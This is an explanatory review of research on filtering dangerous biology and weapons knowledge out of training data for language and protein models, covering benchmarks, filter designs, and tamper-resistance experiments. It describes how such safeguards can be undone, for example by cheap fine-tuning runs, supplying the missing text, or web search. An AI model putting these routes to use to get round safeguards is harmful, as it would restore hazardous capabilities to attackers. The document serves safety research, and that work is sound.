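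The biology part has 1,273 questions with four answer choices each, so random guessing scores 25%. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, perhaps because the question writers took more care to make the right answers complete. Their unfiltered model, trained on 550 billion tokens, scored 53%. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when they were given the answer choices without the questions.

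The team dealt with this in two ways. They discarded the 405 questions that all three of those models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also made a version that hides the options. For each possible answer a, made up of n tokens, they calculated

score(a) = (1/n) log p(a | question)

and counted the answer with the highest score as the model's choice. Dividing by n stops short answers from winning just because they contain fewer tokens to predict. This version, known as a cloze test, has 1,076 questions, because some questions make no sense unless the model can compare the options.

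Neither version measures whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. A model that fails both probably lacks some of the background knowledge needed for an attack, but a model that passes may know only what a good biology student knows.

### The *Deep Ignorance* filters

*Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a filter with two stages. Checking documents against a keyword list clears most of them with little computation, and a classifier can then review the rest.

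The researchers built the list from papers that the WMDP team had selected as close to dangerous biology. They had Llama 3.3 extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text and then confirm that each was relevant to biological risk. After they dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, 6,178 remained. Some are still fairly ordinary, such as "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells". The filter flags a document if it contains at least two terms from the list.

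In a test on labelled documents, the list flagged 98% of those on the target topics (its recall), and 44% of the documents it flagged were on those topics (its precision). More than a third of the test documents were on the target topics, a much larger share than in web text, so the list's precision on web text is probably much lower. The researchers did not measure it there because labelling enough documents would have been too much work.

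For the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned a small existing model as a classifier on 198,184 documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had another model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles, hoping the classifier would recognise the same knowledge in other forms. They set a very low threshold, so a document failed if the classifier gave any part of it a probability above 0.0105 (about 1%) of containing such knowledge.

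The researchers also made a version with a threshold of 0.5, which removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The keyword list alone flagged 8.42%. If the classifier is roughly accurate at this threshold, only about one in nine of the documents that the keyword list flagged was on a target topic.

The main comparison was between an unfiltered model and two filtered ones, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models saw some of their text more than once to reach that total. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter did the same for pretraining, but it used the classifier to review the flagged annealing documents, which lowered the share of annealing documents removed to 4.96%.

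Even when the researchers used both stages on the entire corpus, building and running the filter took only 0.83% as much computation as training one model. The filtering run occupied 80 processors for a day and a half, about 18% as much processor time as a training run. This percentage may be higher because much of the work, such as searching for keywords, does not use these processors efficiently. A developer can reuse the filtered corpus for many models, so filtering requires modest computing resources by either measure.

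### What the filtered models knew

The scores below come from the 868 harder-to-guess questions, the cloze test, and four tests of general knowledge, language and common sense. Random guessing would score 25% on both biology tests.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
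| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the cloze test, which hides the answer options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, so EleutherAI's summary of the result as near chance fits only the cloze test. Some of the remaining lead may come from guessing tricks. Familiarity with the format does not seem to explain it, because extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models equally, by about two points.

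The weak filter's apparent improvement to general ability is probably noise. Most of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the unfiltered model scores 47% in one of the paper's tables and 52% in another. The same noise could hide a small loss. Still, the researchers removed almost a tenth of the documents with little visible damage, and EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much.

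Even with the classifier's review, the filter was imprecise. It discarded a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19, and a programmer's question about how to hinder reverse engineering of a company's software. The classifier also rejected harmless translation exercises, perhaps because it had been trained only on English text.

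The researchers also tried adding misinformation. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers to include errors and mixed the results into the annealing data. This did no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning a filtered model on the false papers often raised its WMDP score. The researchers suspect that the model learned enough about the subject from the papers to guess better.

### Anthropic's CBRN experiment

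Around the same time, Anthropic tested filtering on a broader range of weapons knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of finding harmful CBRN documents. The method that used the least compute searched for names from a list, while the one that used the most had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each document against written rules. Another method trained a "canary" model on harmful text and flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did.

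The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had Claude write some. The harmful examples were answers to WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, scored best, with an F1 of 0.96, but it would have cost too much to use on a whole corpus. The researchers instead used a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, which scored 0.94.

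The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check what the small model had flagged. Although Claude had done better on the test documents, a language model trained on data from this two-step filter scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude had written. Developers who compare only classifier scores could therefore choose the worse filter, so they have to train language models on the filtered data to find out which filter works better.

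With the small classifier alone and a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% relative reduction. Since guessing scores 25%, only the part of the score above 25% counts as knowledge:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's lead over chance was about 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. The raw score fell by 2.9 percentage points, or about 9%. Subtracting chance is the fairer method, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so if both are off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

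The estimated reduction also depends on what a model without relevant knowledge would score. If such a model could score 28% using guessing tricks, rather than 25%, the same two scores would mean a reduction of 51%. The unfiltered model scored lower than someone would on the biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so it presumably had little dangerous knowledge to lose. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a filter can lower WMDP scores without a significant drop in general knowledge, prose or code, but weak evidence of how the filter would affect a much more knowledgeable model.

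### What developers say about released models

OpenAI wrote in 2024, in the system card for GPT-4o (the document describing the model and its tests), that its safety filters for training data covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information. In August 2025 the company reused those filters for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, and said they especially targeted hazardous knowledge of biology. The system card for GPT-5, a closed model released two days later, describes classifiers that help keep harmful or sensitive content out of the training data, but the example it gives is sexual material involving minors, not weapons.

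*Deep Ignorance* also cites Google's open-weight Gemma 3 as a model trained on filtered data. It notes that none of the developers it lists says precisely what they removed, how they found it, how much there was, or how they evaluated the result. Chen and colleagues do not say whether Anthropic has trained any released version of Claude on data filtered with their method.

These statements are therefore hard to use as evidence. If gpt-oss answers a virology question poorly, the filter may have worked, or the model may be too small to know much virology. An outsider would need an unfiltered version of gpt-oss to tell which.

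### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents is wasteful when only a sentence or two is dangerous. Rathi and Radford found that only 23% of the documents in their corpus, FineWeb-Edu, contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. So they tried filtering individual tokens when training models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

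One version of this, called loss masking, changes the quantity that pretraining drives down. Each token gets a weight m, which is 0 if the token belongs to the forget domain and 1 otherwise:

−[m₁ log p(x₁) + m₂ log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + mₙ log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

In one version, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but training never adjusts the parameters to predict them. The other version, removal, also replaces each medical token in the input with a marker.

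Suppose a novel contains the sentence "The captain took two tablets every four hours and reached port on Friday", and the classifier marks the words about the tablets. Loss masking leaves the dose in the text that the model uses to predict "reached port", while removal replaces it with a row of identical markers between "took" and "and". Loss masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical words by processing them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

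Labelling millions of tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features in one of Google's Gemma models. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. A neighbouring token then also counted if it activated at least one, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would be marked, not just "catheter".

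Labeling a whole corpus this way was too slow, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. It reads the text in both directions, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computers depending on what comes before and after it. The classifier combines two 224-million-parameter models, one for each direction. It reached an F1 of 0.89 on web text, compared with 0.81 for an existing general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. A version made of two 61-million-parameter models still scored 0.88, so the advantage did not come from size.

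The researchers then varied the filtering threshold for 521-million-parameter models, filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did. The largest token-filtered models also answered common health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one of them said that a cold is a lack of heat.

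Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training, so a developer can't just clean the data for the final stage. Mislabelled tokens also did a lot of damage, even when there were few of them. A poor classifier could still filter well if the researchers set it to remove far more text and trained a larger model on what remained, but the model also lost some ability in other subjects.

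### How much computation the filter wastes

Rathi and Radford summarise the effect of filtering as an effective compute slowdown. Let C be the computation used to train a filtered model, and L_filtered(C) its average loss on text from the forget domain. Let C′ be the computation at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss, so that

L_unfiltered(C′) = L_filtered(C)

The slowdown is C / C′. If a filtered model trained with 700 units of computation predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10, the slowdown is 70. For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models.

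The ratio is so large partly because loss falls slowly as computation increases. If the loss of unfiltered models is proportional to C^(−α), the definition gives

C / C′ = [L_filtered(C) / L_unfiltered(C)]^(1/α)

With an α of 0.1, chosen only for illustration, a loss 1.4 times as high means a 29-fold slowdown, and a loss 2.4 times as high means a slowdown of about 6,300-fold.

The slowdown is easier to understand as a difference in model size. Rathi and Radford increased training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million. With document filtering, the same size of model does about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million. The smallest model in the main experiments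 had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure apparently relies on extending the unfiltered models' curve below the sizes tested.

The slowdown measures how well a model predicts medical articles on average, but someone planning an attack may need only a few particular facts, so a large slowdown does not show that a model is safe. Loss masking also acts directly on the loss, which exaggerates its advantage when methods are compared by loss, so Rathi and Radford tested their largest models on exam questions too. Document filtering and token filtering both brought scores on two medical exams close to chance, although their slowdowns differed by a factor of more than two hundred.

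The slowdown is also relative to the amount of training. If a developer trained a filtered model with 10²⁶ operations and the slowdown stayed at 7,000, the model would be as capable in the forget domain as an unfiltered one trained with 1.4 × 10²² operations. That is nearly half the computation used to train each *Deep Ignorance* model, and the unfiltered one scored 53% on the biology questions. The slowdown might well be larger for such a model, since it grew with size in the experiments. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn dangerous skills from the few examples a filter misses. An attacker could also restore the knowledge with much less than 7,000 times as much computation, because fine-tuning a finished model takes far less than training a new one.

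### The cost to neighbouring subjects

All three teams found that filtering did little or no damage to unrelated subjects, but their results for related subjects were worse. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt chemistry and biology. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but not on other sciences. The strong *Deep Ignorance* filter lowered the score on MMLU, an exam covering school and professional subjects, from 44.9% to 43.2%.

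The amount of damage a filter appears to do depends on which subjects the researchers count as harmless. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. That makes sense for measuring whether the filter removed what it was meant to remove. But the test doesn't count the loss of virology knowledge that would matter to a medical student who needs help with the subject.

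Better classifiers should reduce the damage, but developers will still have to decide what to do with a document that is useful to both doctors and attackers. Rathi and Radford suggest that the developer of a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to approved users. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so the developer could later train the filtered model on the missing material instead of training a second model from scratch.

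### Can a model refuse what it doesn't understand?

Some researchers have argued that a model needs to know about harmful material to refuse requests for it. Teams led by Shayne Longpre, Kenneth Li and Pratyush Maini found that models trained on less toxic text could be worse at recognising toxicity, or harder to train to behave well around it. If dangerous science works the same way, a filtered model might produce confident nonsense about a weapon instead of refusing.

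Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. It distinguished the two somewhat better when the researchers taught it to give a single refusal marker instead of a sentence.

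They suggest that medicine is easier to refuse than toxic language because a filtered model only has to detect words it has barely learned, whereas insults often consist of ordinary words that are common in harmless text. *Deep Ignorance* proposes a related distinction between knowledge and propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents can remove the facts. A tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests does not depend on precise facts, and a model can learn it from many kinds of text.

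Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for the most common method, removing whole documents, is limited. Anthropic's experiment and *Deep Ignorance* both used this method, which gave the worst refusals in Rathi and Radford's test. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no instruction training, so the researchers did not test how well the models could learn to refuse dangerous biology questions.

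Small models trained with token filtering could tell medical text from other text, but were much worse than unfiltered models at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out all medical content would therefore have trouble teaching the model to refuse questions about infectious disease while still answering questions about neurology as best it can.

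## How well filtering holds after a model is released

Filtering affects what a model has learned by the time its developer releases it. Afterwards, people who download the model can train it on the missing subject. Users of any model, open or closed, can also give it a text on that subject or ask it to infer the missing facts from what it did learn. Of these methods, researchers have studied additional training most thoroughly.

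### Training the knowledge back in

Tamper resistance means how much further training it takes to restore a capability that a safeguard removed. To measure it for *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 24,453 biology papers close to the subject they had filtered out. Each run went through the papers twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. (A step is one adjustment of the parameters.)

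The filtered models learned from the papers, but O'Brien wrote in a summary for other researchers that they still ended well below the unfiltered model. The team also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards like this, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

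Companies often fine-tune downloaded models on their own documents, which can accidentally remove a safeguard. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This is probably because circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights, where almost any training may bring it back, while a filtered model has much less of that knowledge to recover.

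The filtered models were more vulnerable to direct changes to their internal activity than to retraining. Scores rose surprisingly far on the multiple-choice questions but not on the version that hides the options, so the researchers suspect that the gains came mostly from better guessing.

They also admit that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. And since they tried only a few attacks, other attacks would probably extract more from the models.

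### What a run costs

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100. Most of this team works at the UK AI Security Institute. Their estimate starts from the 17 hours that the four fine-tuning runs took on two processors:

2 × 17 = 34 processor-hours for four runs

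34 / 4 = 8.5 processor-hours for an average run

They round this to about 10 for a run that adjusts every parameter. At $5 per processor-hour, such a run costs about $50.

This price covers only computing. Maiwald and colleagues assume that the attacker already has suitable data, though they note that this may not be true and that some groups can't yet fine-tune a language model. The filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one after these runs, so $50 is the price of the largest attempt in *Deep Ignorance*, not of full recovery. But even a run ten times as long would cost only about $500, which would not stop many people who had the data.

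O'Brien, Casper and colleagues think data may be the real obstacle for an attacker. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they suggest a good set of fine-tuning documents could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require help from experts. The $200,000 is a poor guide, though, because it also paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. Many of the relevant papers are public, but knowing which ones to choose is harder, and a novice might have wanted the model precisely because they lacked that expertise. The researchers say nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

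### Why other experiments find much faster recovery

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested filtering alone as a comparison for a different safeguard. Their filtered models needed only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. That is less than a two-thousandth of the 305 million tokens that failed to restore the *Deep Ignorance* models fully. The experiments differed in nearly every respect:

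| | *Deep Ignorance* | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Missing subject | Biology related to weapons | Medicine |
| Removed before training | 8.4% of pretraining documents, selected by keyword | The most medical documents, up to 20% of tokens |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 113 million to 1 billion |
| Training tokens | 550 billion | About 2 to 21 billion |
| Measure of recovery | Answers to test questions | Average loss on medical articles |

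The measure probably explains much of the difference. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them depend more on vocabulary and style than on particular facts. Suppose 5% of the tokens in a medical article depend on facts. After a little practice on medical articles, a filtered model might predict the other 95% slightly better than the unfiltered model, which has had no such practice. If its loss on those tokens is lower by 0.1, its loss on the facts can be higher by 1.9 and the two models will still have the same average, because

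0.95 × 0.1 = 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095

A loss 1.9 higher means the model gives the correct token about a seventh as much probability. Matching the unfiltered model's loss therefore doesn't show that the filtered model has regained the facts.

The subject being filtered matters too. Medicine is broad and overlaps with ordinary biology, so a medical filter leaves plenty of related material in the training data, while the *Deep Ignorance* filter targeted a narrower subject. Small models trained on little text also learn less medicine even without filtering, so a filtered model needs to learn less to match an unfiltered one. Nobody appears to have varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

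*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also measured recovery by loss on medical articles. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal representation of a subject. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing token removal, which replaces each medical token with a marker, took 13 times as many. By this measure, document filtering has a much smaller advantage over safeguards added after training than *Deep Ignorance* suggests.

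### Missing knowledge or slow learning

A filtered model may also be slow to retrain for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested this on two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Different sets of parameters can produce exactly the same answers but respond differently to further training. The researchers rewrote each model in such an equivalent form, adding no knowledge, and then trained it for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions. These are the averages of three runs:

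| Model | Correct on training questions | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model eliminated its disadvantage on the training questions. On new questions it remained six points behind the unfiltered model, though that gap is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The slowed unfiltered model did about as badly on new questions as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

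They support this with a mathematical argument that how much information a model contains doesn't determine how fast it can relearn something. One of their examples has a single parameter, θ, which is also the model's prediction. The model starts at 0 and sees one sensitive example, whose value y is either 1 or −1, along with many harmless examples whose value is 0. The loss on each example is half the squared error. If each training step moves θ halfway to the value it sees, the sensitive example moves θ to 0.5y, and every harmless example after that halves it. After k harmless examples,

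θ = 0.5y × 0.5ᵏ

With no harmless examples afterwards, θ is 0.5y. After ten harmless examples, it is about 0.0005y. The sign of θ determines y in both cases, so both models contain the same information about y. If someone retrains each model on y alone, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, the loss takes 12 steps to fall to 0.01 in the first case and 19 in the second.

This shows that missing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery, though it may still have made a difference in these models. The attack was also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and it used test questions instead of papers, which may have taught the models how to guess. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the number of fine-tuning steps as a direct measure of missing knowledge.

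### Giving the model the missing text

For another test, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that others would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested the models twice, once with only the questions (closed-book) and once with the abstracts as well (open-book).

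The filtered models did well on the open-book version, so they could use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it. Models with circuit breaking had trouble answering even when given the abstract, whether or not they were also filtered. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Filtering has a serious weakness when a model can search the web. A developer might filter a safety agency's report on a chemical plant explosion out of the corpus, but the report would still be on the agency's website. A model with a search tool could find it and explain it to a user almost as if it had learned the material in training. The provider of a closed model can restrict what its search tool returns, but someone running an open-weight model can connect it to any source.

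The researchers argued in 2025 that this kind of attack gives limited extra help, because anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search for themselves. This argument, like the argument that dangerous information is already public, is less convincing when the user needs facts from many documents, because the model may then do most of the selecting and combining.

The open-book test doesn't measure that kind of work, because it always supplies the right passage. A filtered model might search for the wrong things or fail to tell a sound paper from a bad one. If so, filtering would still protect against users who couldn't find and judge papers themselves. An experiment in which filtered models had to find the documents on their own would be more informative.

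For closed models, the same weakness could be useful. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that a provider could train its model on filtered data, keep the dual-use material in a separate library, and let the model consult that library only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get full answers without the provider training a second model, and the provider could withdraw access at any time. The provider would also have to stop the public version from finding the same documents on the web.

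### Working out what is missing

A filter that keeps or removes whole documents can miss short passages in harmless ones. The standard example is GPT-2, which learned basic French from its English training documents. Rathi and Radford quote one of those documents, in which an English speaker says he isn't the cleverest man in the world and adds in French that he is not an idiot. A language filter would correctly classify that document as English and keep it. If technical knowledge is scattered in the same way, a developer would have to discard a lot of harmless text to remove it, which is one argument for filtering tokens instead. However, a specialised laboratory procedure may be harder to learn from scattered passages, because it probably lacks the common words and patterns that recur in stray quotations from a language.

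A model may also infer something that no passage states. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws on information in its training data rather than in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to Berglund and colleagues, who in 2023 fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When the researchers addressed the model as Pangolin, it answered in German.

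In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on data in which no single item was enough to identify a hidden fact. One dataset gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. A model trained on it could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. This kind of inference was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reversed the chatbot experiment in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They trained GPT-4o on the names of fictional chatbots and descriptions of their behaviour, but not on any sample conversations. When they showed it typical responses from the chatbots, it correctly inferred the name of at least one. To do this, it had to explain the responses using facts it had seen only in training.

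These experiments show that a model may still infer a fact after every explicit statement of it has been removed from the training data. But the models only had to connect clues with something they had already learned. GPT-4o had been trained on descriptions of the chatbots, and the earlier model's pretraining data still included information about Paris. A closer test of filtering would remove a technical subject, keep the neighbouring ones, and check whether the model could reconstruct the missing one. *Deep Ignorance* comes closest. Its filtered models were trained on most of ordinary biology, but they did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, so they hadn't reconstructed enough of the missing material to pass.

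### Whether more capable models make this worse

A reader of O'Brien's summary argued that this protection may not last. General science, engineering, fiction and news may contain "shadows" of the knowledge that a filter removed, and a model that reasons better could combine them to recover it. The reader thought that developers could prevent this only by removing most of physics and chemistry from the training data or by weakening the model's ability to reason, and that either would make the model much less useful.

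How convincing this is depends on the kind of knowledge. A capable model might deduce from general chemistry that a certain process could overheat, but not which alarm the operators of a particular plant had switched off, because that doesn't follow from any theory. Much of biology is also hard to deduce, since researchers often learn what a change to an organism does only by trying it. A better reasoner should therefore be able to reconstruct more of what follows from general principles, but would still lack many experimental results unless it could look them up or infer them from related ones.

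It is unclear whether filtering holds up better or worse as models get larger. Rathi and Radford found that filtering slowed learning more in larger models, but also that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to catch up. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed slightly fewer tokens to catch up than their smallest, 100,000 compared with 130,000. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models, which learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text, needed more training to recover. None of the models in these three studies had more than about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models.

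A newer example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it in October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking-related data from both the training corpus and the later training by trial and error, but kept general programming skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

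It failed on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%, but kept most of the ability and still did better than its predecessor. Nobody has independently verified the figures. Hacking may be an especially hard subject to filter, because someone who understands how software works can deduce many of its weaknesses. If so, this case is better evidence for the reader's objection than for what would happen in biology, where more depends on experiments.

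### Is filtering worth its cost at the frontier?

Early in 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided that filtering wasn't the right approach for chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged filtering's main advantage, which is that nobody can extract dangerous knowledge from a model that doesn't have it, even by stealing the weights. But Anthropic had found that removing only the information directly about such weapons made relatively little difference to what its models could do.

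Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought Anthropic could have improved it with more research, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic preferred to screen requests and answers with classifiers, and it can update these classifiers when someone finds a new way to bypass them.

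Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shared Wei's explanation with other researchers. O'Brien replied that he welcomed it but thought people needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. He wanted to know how careful the filters were, whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical work, and whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the documents it removed with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own project, adding general biology text had made up for most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

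O'Brien also suggested a way to avoid much of the harm to science. Like Rathi and Radford, he proposed a filtered model for the public and, for registered biologists, a copy trained further on the missing material. He thought the public version could still be good enough for more than 99% of users. The plan only works if the developer keeps the biologists' version closed.

Another participant in the discussion asked why a developer would filter at all if it had another way to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge. The developer would need that safeguard even with a perfect filter, because a model that can search the web could look the knowledge up.

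One answer to this objection is that such safeguards sometimes fail, and a model that knows less would then do less damage. Anthropic's experiments could help to show how much less, but Wei gave no figures. As O'Brien pointed out in his reply, the objection is also much weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off the classifiers. He and Wei were partly discussing different problems, since Wei had to choose a safeguard for a closed model that already had others.

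O'Brien has since become less confident about open models too. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that filtering alone is not enough for them, because attackers can still fine-tune a model or give it the missing text, and that *Deep Ignorance* may have been too optimistic. In 2025 he had played down both attacks because he thought people with the right documents or a search tool would gain little from a model. He changed his mind partly because of how much AI agents now help him by running his experiments around the clock, even though he knows how to program. Someone who already has the dangerous documents might similarly want a model more for its labour than for its knowledge, and filtering would do little to stop that.

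## Withholding data from biological models

Researchers train some AI models on biological sequences in much the same way as they train others on text. Biologists write these sequences as strings of letters, using 20 letters for the amino acids in proteins and four for the bases in DNA. Evo 2, the subject of *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), learned from 9 trillion letters of DNA by predicting each letter from the ones before it. The ESM family of protein models instead learns by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the protein.

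Natural selection has eliminated most versions of a protein that don't work, so a model that predicts the surviving versions well has learned something about what makes one work. To judge a mutation, researchers hide the position where it occurs and compare the probabilities the model gives to the normal amino acid, a, and the mutant one, b:

score = log p(b | rest of the chain) − log p(a | rest of the chain)

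If the model assigns a probability of 40% to *a* and 2% to *b*, the score is about −3, which suggests that the mutation damages the protein. Such predictions can help design medicines and vaccines, but they could also help someone work out which changes would make a virus more dangerous. Genome models can also design whole viruses. *Large genome models used to design new viruses* describes how researchers used them to write the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, all closely related to an existing virus.

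### Why developers left out viruses

The makers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants) from its training data, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted to avoid spreading "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses" (quoted in Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*). EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* describes a similar choice for ESM3-open, a protein model trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins. The company removed virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins.

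Both models have open weights, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports over 100,000 downloads of the Evo 2 models from Hugging Face alone. Black and colleagues call data exclusion the default safeguard for such models, and say researchers are only beginning to explore whether chatbot safeguards, such as refusal training, could work for them. Exclusion is also easier with biological data than with prose, because sequence databases usually record which organism a sequence came from. A developer can therefore remove most viral sequences by their labels, without training a classifier to recognise them.

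The exclusions made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. Evo 2's makers tried to make their model generate proteins from disease-causing viruses and described the results as "effectively random", according to ScienceBlog.

Some developers rely on safeguards other than withholding data. According to *ESMC 6B*, Biohub evaluated this protein model for misuse and then released its weights. Biohub restricts keywords and sequences linked to controlled pathogens on its own website, but those restrictions don't apply to downloaded copies of the model. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 AI models in biology, so safeguards are likely to have gaps if each developer chooses its own.

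### Training with and without viral proteins

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reported training 23 protein models from scratch to measure the effects of withholding data. The models used the design of ESM-2, an earlier protein model, and had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters. The training data came from UniRef50, a database that groups similar proteins and keeps one representative of each group.

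The researchers compared the full dataset with four filtered ones. Each filter removed everything that the narrower ones did:

| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

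They trained the four smaller sizes on all five datasets, and the largest on the full dataset and the two most heavily filtered ones. They then gave every model three tests:

- Predicting hidden amino acids in 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that were not in the training data.
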